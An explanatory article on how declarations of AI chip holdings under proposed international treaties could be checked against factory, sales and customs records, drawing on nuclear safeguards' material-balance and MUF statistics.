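# Checking Declarations of AI Chips Against Factory, Sales and Trade Records

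## What a state would declare and which records could test it

AI chips are specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The most capable models need many thousands of them, so several groups of researchers have proposed treaties that would limit AI development by limiting, or at least monitoring, the chips. No such treaty exists yet. Under one, each state would start with a declaration, a formal statement to an international body of the types, numbers and locations of the AI chips it holds.

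Suppose a state declares 140,000 chips and lists the addresses where they are kept. Inspectors can visit every address and still learn little about chips kept elsewhere. One way to check for missing chips is to use factory output, sales and customs records to estimate, independently of the declaration, how many chips the state should have, and then compare that estimate with the declared total. Nuclear inspectors have done much the same with uranium and plutonium for decades.

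Those inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In a report on its safeguards, the IAEA (2013) asserts both a right and a duty to check that declarations are correct and complete. A declaration is correct if what it lists exists as described, and complete if nothing that should be on it is missing.

Correctness is easier to check than completeness. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a possible method for chips in which inspectors pick a random sample of the identifiers that a data centre has reported, and the operator has to produce those chips. Checking completeness requires a different kind of inspection, even inside a declared building. Inspectors would count everything in the server rooms, search rooms that supposedly hold no chips, and watch the exits in case someone carries hardware out ahead of them.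 Outside the declared buildings, they have no list to sample from, so a state that kept a tenth of its chips in an unlisted warehouse could pass every sample check. The IAEA also began with correctness, and an article in its *Bulletin* concedes that nobody can settle completeness "without a high level of co-operation with the State".

### From wafer to scrap

Records help because a chip leaves a paper trail before it reaches any warehouse. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the same circuit many times on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A saw then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. A packaging plant mounts one or more working dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies them with data, and joins everything into a package. The package is what most people mean by "a chip". Server builders install packages in servers, which then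 go into data centres.

| Step | Record | Who holds it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Production orders, output logs | Foundry, and whoever placed the order | Wafers |
| Cutting and first test | Yield reports | Foundry, chip designer | Working dies |
| Packaging | Output logs, deliveries of HBM | Packaging plant, memory maker | Packages, memory stacks |
| Final test | Test logs | Test house, chip designer | Working packages |
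| Server assembly | Parts receipts, build records | Server builder | Packages in, servers out |
| Sale | Purchase orders, invoices, company accounts | Designer, server builder, distributor, reseller | Chips or servers on invoices, dollars in accounts |
| Shipment | Waybills, export filings, customs entries | Carriers, customs services at both ends | Boxes, servers, weight, dollars |
| Installation | Receiving reports, inventory logs | Data-centre operator | Servers and chips on site |
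| Scrapping | Replacement logs, destruction certificates | Operator, recycler | Chips removed |

Most of the difficulty is in the right-hand column, because the unit keeps changing. Converting wafers to dies requires knowing the yield, the share of dies that work. Converting dies to packages requires knowing the design, and even a manufacturer's public statement can mislead. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, put shipments of its Blackwell generation at six million through October 2025, outside China. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales, points out that he was counting dies. Each Blackwell package holds two dies, so the figure amounts to three million packages, which are what people usually mean by chips. An inspector who read the six million as packages would overcount by three million. The most common Blackwell product is a rack with 72 packages,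 which different records could list as 1 rack, 72 chips or 144 dies.

The company named in the records can also change along the supply chain. Google designs its own AI chip, the TPU, but Broadcom, another chip company, places the manufacturing orders with the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes three routes to the final customer: directly from Nvidia, from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, or through distributors and then resellers. There are only a few large distributors, but the resellers are numerous, small and scattered around the world. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow the paper trail of every chip through them. They would trace a random sample instead, and they warn that a seller can forge documents.

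American exporters must file the details of each shipment electronically before it leaves. The Commerce Department, the Census Bureau and the customs service can read those filings, but the public cannot. The filings add up to a total of what has left the country over the years, which can differ from what a buyer has in its data centre today. Checking current stock requires the operator's own inventory log. Avellar and Grunewald note that US rules generally do not require foreign buyers to keep one, except for a class of pre-approved data centres that must also report twice a year.

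Timing causes mismatches even when a state declares its chips honestly. Nvidia and its rivals book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. Weeks or months can pass before the chip runs in a data centre, so a comparison of sales up to 31 December with chips installed on that date will show fewer chips installed than sold.

Breakdowns can explain only small losses from a state's stock of chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a stock of 100,000 would lose 450 a year. A state that wrote off 5,000 could have good reasons, such as retiring an old generation, but it would have to give them. It might also be lying. Baker lists false reports that chips have been melted among the ways to hide them, and proposes stationing inspectors at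 the furnace.

One advantage of the early steps is that different companies hold the records. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* converts estimated chip sales back into three inputs (logic wafers, wafers for advanced packaging, and HBM) and compares the result with what analysts think the suppliers could provide. If a packaging plant under-reported its output, the memory makers' deliveries to it would be too high for the output it declared. To hide the difference, separate businesses, often in different countries, would have to coordinate false records.

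### The chip balance

With those records in hand, the arithmetic is short:

Expected holdings = opening stock + domestic production + imports − exports − chips retired or destroyed

This is the material balance used in nuclear safeguards, applied to chips instead of uranium. Nuclear inspectors call the difference between recorded and measured stock "material unaccounted for" and judge it against a calculated error margin. For chips, two differences are worth computing. Subtracting declared holdings from expected holdings tests whether the declaration is complete, and subtracting what inspectors find from declared holdings tests whether it is correct.

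Suppose the state that declared 140,000 chips began the year with 100,000, made 20,000, imported 50,000, exported 10,000 and scrapped 5,000. According to these records, it should have 155,000, which is 15,000 more than it declared. Inspectors then visit the declared sites and find 138,000, which is 2,000 fewer than declared. Those 2,000 are missing from known sites, so the inspectors can ask the people there about the inventory log. The 15,000 are missing from the declaration itself, and the calculation doesn't show where they are. They might be in a secret data centre or in a warehouse awaiting servers, or someone might have entered an import twice.

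A surplus would also be informative. If the same state had declared 170,000 chips, it would be disclosing 15,000 that the records had missed. The disclosure might seem reassuring about the state, but it would cast doubt on the records, because other chips could have gone unrecorded through the same channel.

The balance's main weakness is that it can only catch chips that appear in somebody's records. If smugglers bring in another 30,000 chips with no customs entry and the state leaves them off its declaration, expected and declared holdings both stay the same, and the gap remains 15,000. The check therefore depends heavily on whose records supply each figure. For a state that buys its chips abroad, the import figure can come from the seller's files and the exporting country's customs service, neither of which the buyer controls. A state that makes its own chips can cheat more easily, because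 the production figure comes from factories on its own soil, and chips that never cross a border leave no customs record. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, for example, sells its AI chips mostly inside China. In nearly every case, the state being tested also supplies the retirement figure.

### What has to be settled before anyone counts

The parties would first have to agree on which chips qualify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, defines AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI computations and leaves the exact wording to a future annex. Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. The difficulty is modest for current AI chips, which can be recognised by their large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying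 matrices, according to the treaty notes on the website If Anyone Builds It.

Scher and colleagues instead use a size threshold, requiring owners to report any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This is sensible for enforcement but complicates the balance, because the sales records include every chip and the declaration would include only those in larger clusters. A thousand university laboratories with ten H100s each could lawfully leave 10,000 chips off the list. The notes in If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation* predict that few such chips will remain once the states have catalogued the clusters. Hobbyists, at least, should not add many, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025. But either the declaration has to cover every qualifying chip or someone has to estimate the number of exempt chips and subtract them. Otherwise, states that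 have complied will appear to be hiding chips.

Inspectors will want to count chips, because chips have serial numbers. But a plain count treats weak and strong chips alike, and a state could declare all its older chips while hiding a smaller number of its best ones. The usual remedy is to measure in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI estimates that one Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 of them. The 15,000 missing chips in the example would therefore be 15,000 H100-equivalents if they were H100s, but about 34,500 if they were TPUv7s. It seems best to run the balance separately for each model and convert only at the end, to judge how much a gap matters.

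The H100-equivalent itself has more than one definition. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets it at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their 8-bit speed, on the grounds that AI companies now use 8-bit arithmetic widely, and uses the 16-bit figure for chips without an 8-bit mode. The choice hardly matters for most chips because, like the H100, they run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. But a chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits and had no 8-bit mode would count as one H100-equivalent under the draft treaty and about half of one in Epoch AI's tables, so a state with many such chips would have a stake in which definition is used.

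States may find it hardest to agree on which of them should declare a given chip. A chip in a Malaysian data centre could belong to an American cloud company that rents it to a Chinese firm. Malaysia could declare it as the chip's location, the United States as the owner's base, or China as the renter's. Existing data sets follow different rules. Epoch AI's tables of chip owners list rented chips under the cloud company and, as of early 2026, did not record the countries where chips were located. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so these two leading AI developers would barely appear in a count by owner.

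Nvidia's own accounts follow yet another rule. In the *Segment Information* note to its fiscal 2026 accounts, Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where the customer has its headquarters, and cautions that the goods may have gone elsewhere. In a quarterly filing from the same year, quoted by the hardware news site Wccftech, Nvidia attributed 22% of the quarter's revenue to Singapore by billing address, and added that customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing while the products are almost always shipped elsewhere. Anyone who counted that revenue as imports into Singapore would wrongly conclude that it had a very large stock of chips.

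The balance itself has to count chips by territory, because imports and exports are border crossings. If chips were counted by owner, a state's holdings could jump when one company bought another, even though no chip had moved, and if they were counted by renter, holdings could change by the hour. But a state could avoid a purely territorial count if its firms built their data centres in a neighbouring country. The IAEA's mandate covers the equivalent case for nuclear material, because it applies to material in a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere. A chip treaty could do the same by keeping the balance territorial and asking for a separate list of the chips each state's firms own or rent abroad, as long as the two are not added together.

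### Few factories, many old chips

The method looks feasible mainly because so few companies make AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates packaging, that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM, and that only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the notes on *If Anyone Builds It* estimate that perhaps two or three plants support the process TSMC uses to make most of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20.

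Because new chips start out in so few places, a treaty body could give each one an identifier and record who held it at each step from factory to disposal (a chain of custody). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a registry to the accounts that states keep of nuclear material. Once running, the registry would supply most of the data for the production and import terms of the balance.

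No treaty body would have recorded the opening stock, because companies would already have been selling AI chips for years when the treaty took effect. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that millions of these chips existed and that, to their knowledge, nobody tracked them centrally. The total has since grown a great deal. Koopmanschap and Barten, working from Epoch AI's data, start from 20.2 million chips and can name the owning company for 15.7 million. Another 1.12 million went to China, and 3.36 million went to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. They expect that further work would trace much of the remainder and leave roughly a million chips with no known owner. A territorial balance would also require the chips' locations, which are often unknown even when the owner is known. The data centres that Epoch AI had identified housed just 15% of the chips.

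Scher and colleagues argue that the old stock matters even if new chips soon outnumber it, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A hidden cluster is no less capable when the rest of the world buys more. Epoch AI puts the typical working life of an Nvidia chip at three to six years, so a hoard from before the treaty would eventually wear out. Until then, any error in the count of the opening stock carries over unchanged into every later balance.

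Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of past sales records from chipmakers, server builders and distributors. They think that even classified government projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point, which is plausible for purchases made before a treaty gave buyers a reason to hide them. Chips that have since passed through resellers will be harder to trace, especially as they spread to small owners. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and steer them to cloud services instead, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centres.

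The example shows how much the opening stock matters. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals for its sales estimates where it can, and most run from about two thirds of the median to one and a half times the median. If the state's opening stock were that uncertain, the 100,000 would become a range of 67,000 to 150,000, and expected holdings would range from 122,000 to 205,000. The declared 140,000 would fall well inside that range, so nobody could tell whether 15,000 chips were really missing. Epoch AI works from public accounts and press reports. A treaty body with access to the vendors' own ledgers should be able to estimate much more precisely how many chips they sold, but it would still have to find out where the chips went after the sale.

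## What treaty drafts and verification proposals ask for

A vendor's sales records help only if the vendor is required to disclose them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the fullest attempt to write down that duty and the state's duty to declare its chips. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to postpone AI far more capable than people. An online version from If Anyone Builds It, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, presents the text as an illustration and notes that its drafters are not policymakers. The idea of keeping accounts for chips came earlier, from papers of 2023 and 2024 that borrowed it from nuclear arms control.

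### How the idea began

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker imagined a treaty under which every cutting-edge AI chip has a unique identifier. States would keep an international organisation up to date on the location of each chip and each chip-making machine. They could keep data-centre-quality chips only in factories, data centres, stores and destruction plants, or for a limited time in transit between them. Baker described the treaty to show what inspectors could do, and did not recommend it. He credits concurrent work by Yonadav Shavit, who had included chip accounts in a wider scheme for monitoring AI training.

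Most of Baker's appendix goes through the ways in which a state could get chips to an undeclared place, with checks for each.

| Way to hide chips | Checks Baker suggests |
|---|---|
| A declared factory under-reports its output | Meters on the machines or their power supply; records of materials bought; a watch on everything leaving the gates |
| A declared factory runs undeclared machines | Inspections; a search for secret rooms; records of machines and materials bought |
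| A state builds a secret factory | Satellites; sales records of the firms that equip factories; inspections of suspect sites |
| Someone removes chips from a declared data centre or store | Random checks of identifiers; cameras |
| Someone removes chips in transit | Cameras on the way; random checks at the destination |
| Someone reports chips as destroyed and keeps them | Inspectors and cameras at the destruction plant, or a storage period long enough to make the chips obsolete |

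A chip balance would catch only some of these. It would catch a factory that under-reports if the production figure came from the factory's suppliers, and a theft in transit if the seller's books showed a delivery that the buyer never declared. Detecting a faked destruction or the removal of chips from a declared data centre requires physical inspection. The totals would still agree in both cases, because the removed chips would remain on the declaration and the supposedly destroyed ones would be counted in the state's own retirement figure.

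Baker gives a formula for how much looking is enough. Suppose a list contains N chips, and M of them are missing from where the list puts them. To have a probability p of hitting at least one missing chip, inspectors need to examine this many, chosen at random:

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

In the earlier example, a state declared 140,000 chips and 2,000 of them were not at their declared sites. About 160 random checks would give inspectors a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Baker also applied the formula to a deliberately enormous world stock of 2.5 billion chips. Assuming a violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 chips, he got 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year. By his rough estimate, nuclear inspectors already examine about 140,000 items a year.

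The arithmetic holds only if operators must produce the chips selected for inspection. An operator could claim that those chips had left the day before, so Baker would require sites to keep every chip for a minimum period. Inspectors would also have to check that the hardware runs, because serial numbers alone aren't enough. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which American prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro shipped servers to China and staged non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, for the inspectors.

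In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose using records that a government can study without the suspected state's consent, starting with customs data. If a region's imports of AI chips suddenly rose far above what its declared facilities needed, they would treat that as a sign of non-compliance. They would also have banks flag large purchases of AI hardware, and would compare those reports with the customs data.

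A surge in imports seems to be weaker evidence than Wasil and colleagues suggest, since a trading hub that re-exports servers would show one too. A patient buyer could also avoid causing a surge. A state that normally imports 50,000 chips a year could add 500 a month without attracting attention and have 18,000 extra after three years. Wasil and colleagues list two ways to get around customs data, making chips at home and using older ones. Their proposed factory inspections, which would measure how many chips a plant produces, deal with the first, but older chips are a problem for every proposal.

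### The draft treaty's chip clauses

MIRI's draft turns these suggestions into obligations with deadlines. Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster above the threshold of 16 H100s, move it into a declared facility and file a register with the treaty's technical body. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Members would have to update it at least every 90 days and announce any transfer at least 14 days ahead, and the technical body would have to approve the transfer.

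The threshold applies to both memory and computing capacity. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second join them, or if they work together over a network. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would qualify. Scher and colleagues chose the threshold partly by calculating what an unmonitored owner could do with a cluster that size. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the point at which monitoring of training begins under the draft. They would take about two years to reach 10^24, above which the draft bans training.

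Two clauses in the draft would make the chip balance much easier to trust. States normally report their own figure for retired chips, but under the draft a broken or surplus chip counts as working until the technical body has certified its destruction, and owners may not salvage parts without permission. Monitors would supply the production figure by following chips through fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. They would also cover the factories that make high-bandwidth memory, and any production that can't be monitored would have to stop.

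The draft is less clear about who sees the sales records. One article gives inspectors access to relevant records and lets the technical body demand chain-of-custody documents for transfers. But under the appendix on locating chips, each country's own authorities get the complete records of chipmakers, server builders and distributors, while international inspectors might only spot-check a limited sample. A sample would not give inspectors the totals they need to balance sales against declared chips. If only the US government can add up Nvidia's sales and only the Chinese government can add up Huawei's, each has to trust the other's figures for a large part of the total.

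A sample could still test either correctness or completeness, depending on where it starts. Baker's inspectors start from the declaration and look for the chip, which tests correctness. To test completeness, they would start from a sale and look for the chip in the declaration. In the example, the records show 155,000 chips in the state, but it declared only 140,000, so nearly one in ten is missing from the declaration. By Baker's formula, tracing just 23 chips from the sales records would give a 90% chance of finding at least one of the missing chips. The inspectors would not need to see the whole ledger, but they would need to know that the sample was drawn from all of it. A seller with a second set of books could defeat this check. The inspectors would also have to rule out innocent explanations for any chip they failed to find, such as a resale to a small owner who is exempt from declaring.

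Baker has no separate procedure for chips sold before the treaty. Scher and colleagues propose one based on past sales records. Their treaty text requires a full register within 120 days, but their appendix has authorities spend two years searching for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, so the first declarations would probably be incomplete even if nobody cheated. Smuggled chips are a further problem, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. That range is wide enough to leave a very large cluster unaccounted for. To find these chips, they propose monitoring repair shops and resale networks, and governments could buy broken chips to prevent secret repairs.

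### How large a gap would count

The draft treaty's chip articles include no error margin like the one nuclear inspectors calculate, and they leave the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex. Its appendix would have authorities reconcile declared clusters with actual chip distributions, but it gives no rule for deciding when a difference is too big. Wasil and colleagues' test is whether imports are "far exceeding the known requirements" of declared sites, which identifies a data source but leaves the threshold to whoever applies the test.

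Baker comes closest, in a footnote saying that if a treaty is meant to catch some number of hidden chips, the number inspectors tolerate on each route has to be smaller, or the tolerated misses will add up to a violation. For example, if a treaty must not miss 10,000 chips across the six routes in the table, inspectors who would overlook up to 9,000 on each route could overlook 54,000 in all. Dividing the allowance equally would leave fewer than 1,700 per route. Baker doesn't say whether factory meters or customs records could be that accurate, and his formula covers sampling error but not errors in the records themselves.

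*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reconcile declared computing time with sensor readings. Power meters and other sensors would estimate how much work a known data centre had done, and the jobs its operator declared would have to add up to that total. This could expose secret work on declared chips but not the existence of secret chips. The paper treats finding those as a separate goal.

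In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that they expected about a million chips to remain without a known owner, and they used that figure as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound depends on the estimate that manufacturers made 20.2 million chips in total. If the true total were a tenth higher, there would be another two million chips that nobody had begun to trace, twice as many as the bound allows.

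### Outsiders and trade secrets

A state outside the treaty files no declaration, so there is nothing to compare with the sellers' records. Baker accepts that his scheme works only if such states are cautious, far behind, deterred or somehow blocked. MIRI's draft is meant to block them. It would presume approval for sales of AI chips between members and denial for sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone else. Outsiders could still rent chips inside member states, where the treaty body would be watching. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* present access to chips as a reason to join.

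The ban on outside sales would also protect the balance, though the drafters don't give this as a reason for it. Without the ban, a member could claim that 10,000 missing chips had been exported to a non-member, whose government would have no obligation to confirm that they had arrived.

Taiwan, the home of TSMC, could be the most important non-signatory. Its diplomatic position may keep it from signing, yet nearly every party's chip balance starts with production there. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement for chips similar to the nuclear one, in which Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

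The secrecy concerns in these proposals are mainly about models, data and code. Chip accounts reveal less. Baker's chief worry is that states would have to disclose where their data centres are, and he answers that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Sales figures are also sensitive. American export filings are closed to the public, and in September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald suggested a secure platform through which accredited auditors could see the relevant ones. These auditors could presumably add up a seller's shipments by country and give a treaty body only the totals.

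Avellar and Grunewald, though, rate document checks low in effectiveness and on-site inspections high. They expect documents alone to work only against cheats of low to moderate sophistication. A government determined to hide chips would be much harder to catch. *The Closing Window*, from August 2026, recommends that states start identifying stockpiles now, at home and abroad, rather than wait for a treaty.

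### Follow the chips or find the buildings

An inspectorate could also search for secret data centres directly instead of checking records. Scher and Thiergart argue that this should not be the main method, first because the buildings can be small. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a state that wanted 100,000 chips could put 5,000 in each of 20 places. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Such a site would be hard to identify by its power use, since around 500 data centres worldwide already draw more than 10 megawatts. Detection also keeps getting harder because chips do more work per watt every year.

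Their second reason is that most data centres have nothing to do with AI. More than 80% of the industry's electricity goes to other work, some of it on classified government networks, and inspectors who demanded entry to every large site would meet much resistance and learn little. The third is that the supply chain is narrow, so chips start out from only a few places, while hidden buildings could be anywhere.

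Koopmanschap and Barten agree about the supply chain, but somebody would still have to find the chips already in unknown hands when the treaty begins. They ask how small a site must be to escape notice. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 megawatts, a data centre needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of its size. At 1,000, its chillers resemble those of a hotel or supermarket, and at 100 it fits in a 12-metre container. A satellite-image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, though its sample had only four of these. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is actively hiding it.

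Opinions about how large a data centre must be for searches to find it have shifted a little. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought searches might find data centres with more than 50,000 chips. A year later, Scher and his co-drafters at MIRI judged that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. Baker and colleagues list satellite imagery among the less robust supplementary methods and give a larger role to whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

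Few proposals use only one approach. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations and six include satellites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025), for instance, combines factory inspections, production tracking and a registry with satellites and power monitoring. The proposals differ mainly on which method to rely on when the other finds nothing.

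Whether a satellite search or a check of the accounts is more likely to detect hidden chips probably depends on how a state hides them. If it spread 100,000 chips across 20 sites of 5,000 each, satellites might miss every site, but there would still be a gap of 100,000 in the accounts. A single site of 15,000 chips could well be found by its cooling equipment, but in the earlier example a gap of 15,000 was too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the opening stock.

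## Material unaccounted for in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have a standard way of deciding whether a gap in the accounts is too large to be a measurement error. They start with the gap itself, material unaccounted for (MUF). The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the usual equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock the operator physically measured at the start of the period, X is everything added since, Y is everything removed, and PE is the stock measured at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. Operators work this out separately for each defined area of a plant, typically once a year.

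Suppose a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium. It takes in 8,000 kg and sends out 7,990 kg as product and waste, so its book inventory at the end of the year is 510 kg. The staff then clean out the equipment and measure 480 kg of plutonium. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference, 30 kg. MUF is positive when the staff find less than expected and negative when they find more.

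The IAEA judges how much a gap matters by comparing it with the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium, an amount containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 10 tonnes for natural uranium, which needs a great deal of processing before it can be used in a weapon. The kind of material can therefore matter more than the weight. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) cites a discrepancy of 19.8 kg that inspectors found at an Iranian laboratory in 2011. The material was natural uranium metal and process waste, so the discrepancy was about 0.2% of a significant quantity, whereas the same weight of plutonium would have been more than two significant quantities.

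The 30 kg in the example is nearly four significant quantities of plutonium. Whether anyone should worry about it depends on how accurately the plant can measure.

### How the errors combine

Shoman (2024) points out in *MAPIT User's Guide*, the manual for a program that tests nuclear accounts, that counting is the only measurement that can be perfectly accurate. For other measurements, Shoman treats the measured value as the true value multiplied by (1 + r + s), where r is a random error and s a systematic one. A random error changes with every measurement, so readings that are too high partly cancel readings that are too low. A systematic error, such as the bias from a badly calibrated scale, pushes every reading the same way until someone recalibrates the instrument.

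Suppose the 8,000 kg arrives in 100 batches of 80 kg. If each weighing has a random error of 1%, a typical batch is wrong by 0.8 kg, but the error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of batches, so the total is wrong by about 8 kg, or 0.1%. If instead the scale reads 1% high, every batch is recorded as 0.8 kg too heavy and the total is wrong by 80 kg. Weighing the material in smaller batches would reduce the random error in the total but not the error from the scale.

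The standard deviation that measurement error alone would give the MUF is called sigma-MUF. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* derives it by adding up the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) of the four terms. For a plant with one measuring point for each flow and one for the stock, the result is:

σ² = X²(r₁² + s₁²) + Y²(r₂² + s₂²) + (PB² + PE²)r₃² + (PB − PE)²s₃²

Here r₁ and s₁ are the relative errors in the total input, r₂ and s₂ those in the output, and r₃ and s₃ those in the stock. Systematic errors don't usually cancel, but those in the last term can. If the same instrument reads 1% high at the start and end of the year, it overstates both stocks, and most of the overstatement cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

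The example assumes a systematic error of 0.7% in both the input and the output and a random error of 1% in each stock, and ignores other errors. The input and output then contribute 56 kg each, and the two stocks about 5 kg each. Sigma-MUF is the square root of the sum of these errors squared, so it is about 80 kg rather than 122 kg, and nearly all of it comes from the input and output. The missing 30 kg is well within what measurement error alone could produce at a plant of this size.

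### Setting the alarm

Even at an honest plant, the MUF would exceed one sigma about one year in six, so inspectors need a higher threshold. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) explains how to choose it. The MUF combines many separate measurements, so it approximately follows a normal distribution around the true loss. If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of years at an honest plant, the threshold is 1.65 sigma, or 132 kg in the example.

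A true loss of 132 kg, the alarm threshold, would trigger an alarm only half the time, because measurement error is equally likely to raise or lower the MUF. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the loss must exceed the threshold by 1.65 sigma. The smallest loss that inspectors can detect reliably is therefore about 3.3 sigma, or 264 kg (33 significant quantities).

| True loss in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
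|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 264 kg | 33 | 95% |

An operator who removed one bomb's worth of plutonium a year would hardly be more likely to set off the alarm than one who removed nothing.

If inspectors raise the threshold, they get fewer false alarms but miss more real losses. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards* (Burr, Bonner and colleagues) gives the usual range as two to three sigma. At three sigma, a plant that had diverted nothing would have a false alarm about once in 740 years, but the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect would rise to 372 kg.

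Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, would accept more false alarms, as travellers do at airport security. In their later paper, Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman warn that operators who get too many false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off. The extra alarms also seem to improve detection only slightly. Lowering the threshold to one sigma would triple the false alarms, to one in about six years, but would only reduce the detectable loss from 264 kg to 212 kg.

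### The case against large plants

The 8,000 kg figure matches the annual plutonium throughput of a real plant, Rokkasho in Japan, which was designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about 1% of it plutonium. Kuperman and colleagues quote Shirley Johnson, who once headed the IAEA's safeguards project there, as giving the same figures, with a 1% uncertainty on 8,000 kg amounting to 80 kg.

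Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had made the underlying argument in 1990. The IAEA's stated aim was to detect the loss of one significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month, and its advisers recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95% with fewer than 5% false alarms. According to Lyman, Miller calculated that annual balances at a plant like Rokkasho could reliably detect a loss only if it was at least 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. His figure is slightly lower than 264 kg because it appears to assume a throughput of about 7,500 kg. Miller thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by the IAEA's own aim, and by that standard they failed at every large plant that handled plutonium in bulk.

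The IAEA had already adopted a relaxed goal based on what current instruments could detect, more or less conceding that large plants couldn't meet the original one. Reliably detecting a loss of 8 kg requires a measurement uncertainty (sigma) of no more than 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of Rokkasho's throughput. Bonner and colleagues, most of whom worked at the IAEA, accept that large plants can't achieve this. They show that a plant a tenth of Rokkasho's size would also miss the target, even with measurements twice as accurate.

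Lyman revisited the argument fifteen years later and found little progress. In 2001 the IAEA still expected an error of 1% at reprocessing plants, the figure Miller had used. The agency's criteria no longer included the relaxed goal, which Lyman suspected was a way to hide how poor the method was. Johnson acknowledged in 2006 that even an error of 0.7 to 0.8% at Rokkasho would leave the system far from its aim. By the 3.3-sigma rule, the smallest detectable loss would then be 185 to 211 kg, an improvement on 264 kg but still enough for more than 20 bombs.

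### More balances, cameras and sensors

The most obvious remedy is to balance the accounts more often. About 154 kg passes through a plant of this size in a week, and 1% of that is only 1.5 kg. If the flows were the only source of error, a weekly balance could reliably detect a loss of 5 kg. Miller made this point too, and showed that weekly inventories could catch the sudden removal of one significant quantity.

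But a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment, so nobody can do one every week. Operators would instead have to estimate the plutonium inside running machinery, a method called near-real-time accountancy. Errors in measuring the stock, which hardly mattered over a year, then become the main problem. In the example they come to about 7 kg, which alone would raise the smallest detectable weekly loss to about 23 kg. The real figure could be much higher, because one system Rokkasho uses for such estimates has an uncertainty of 6%, according to Kuperman and colleagues.

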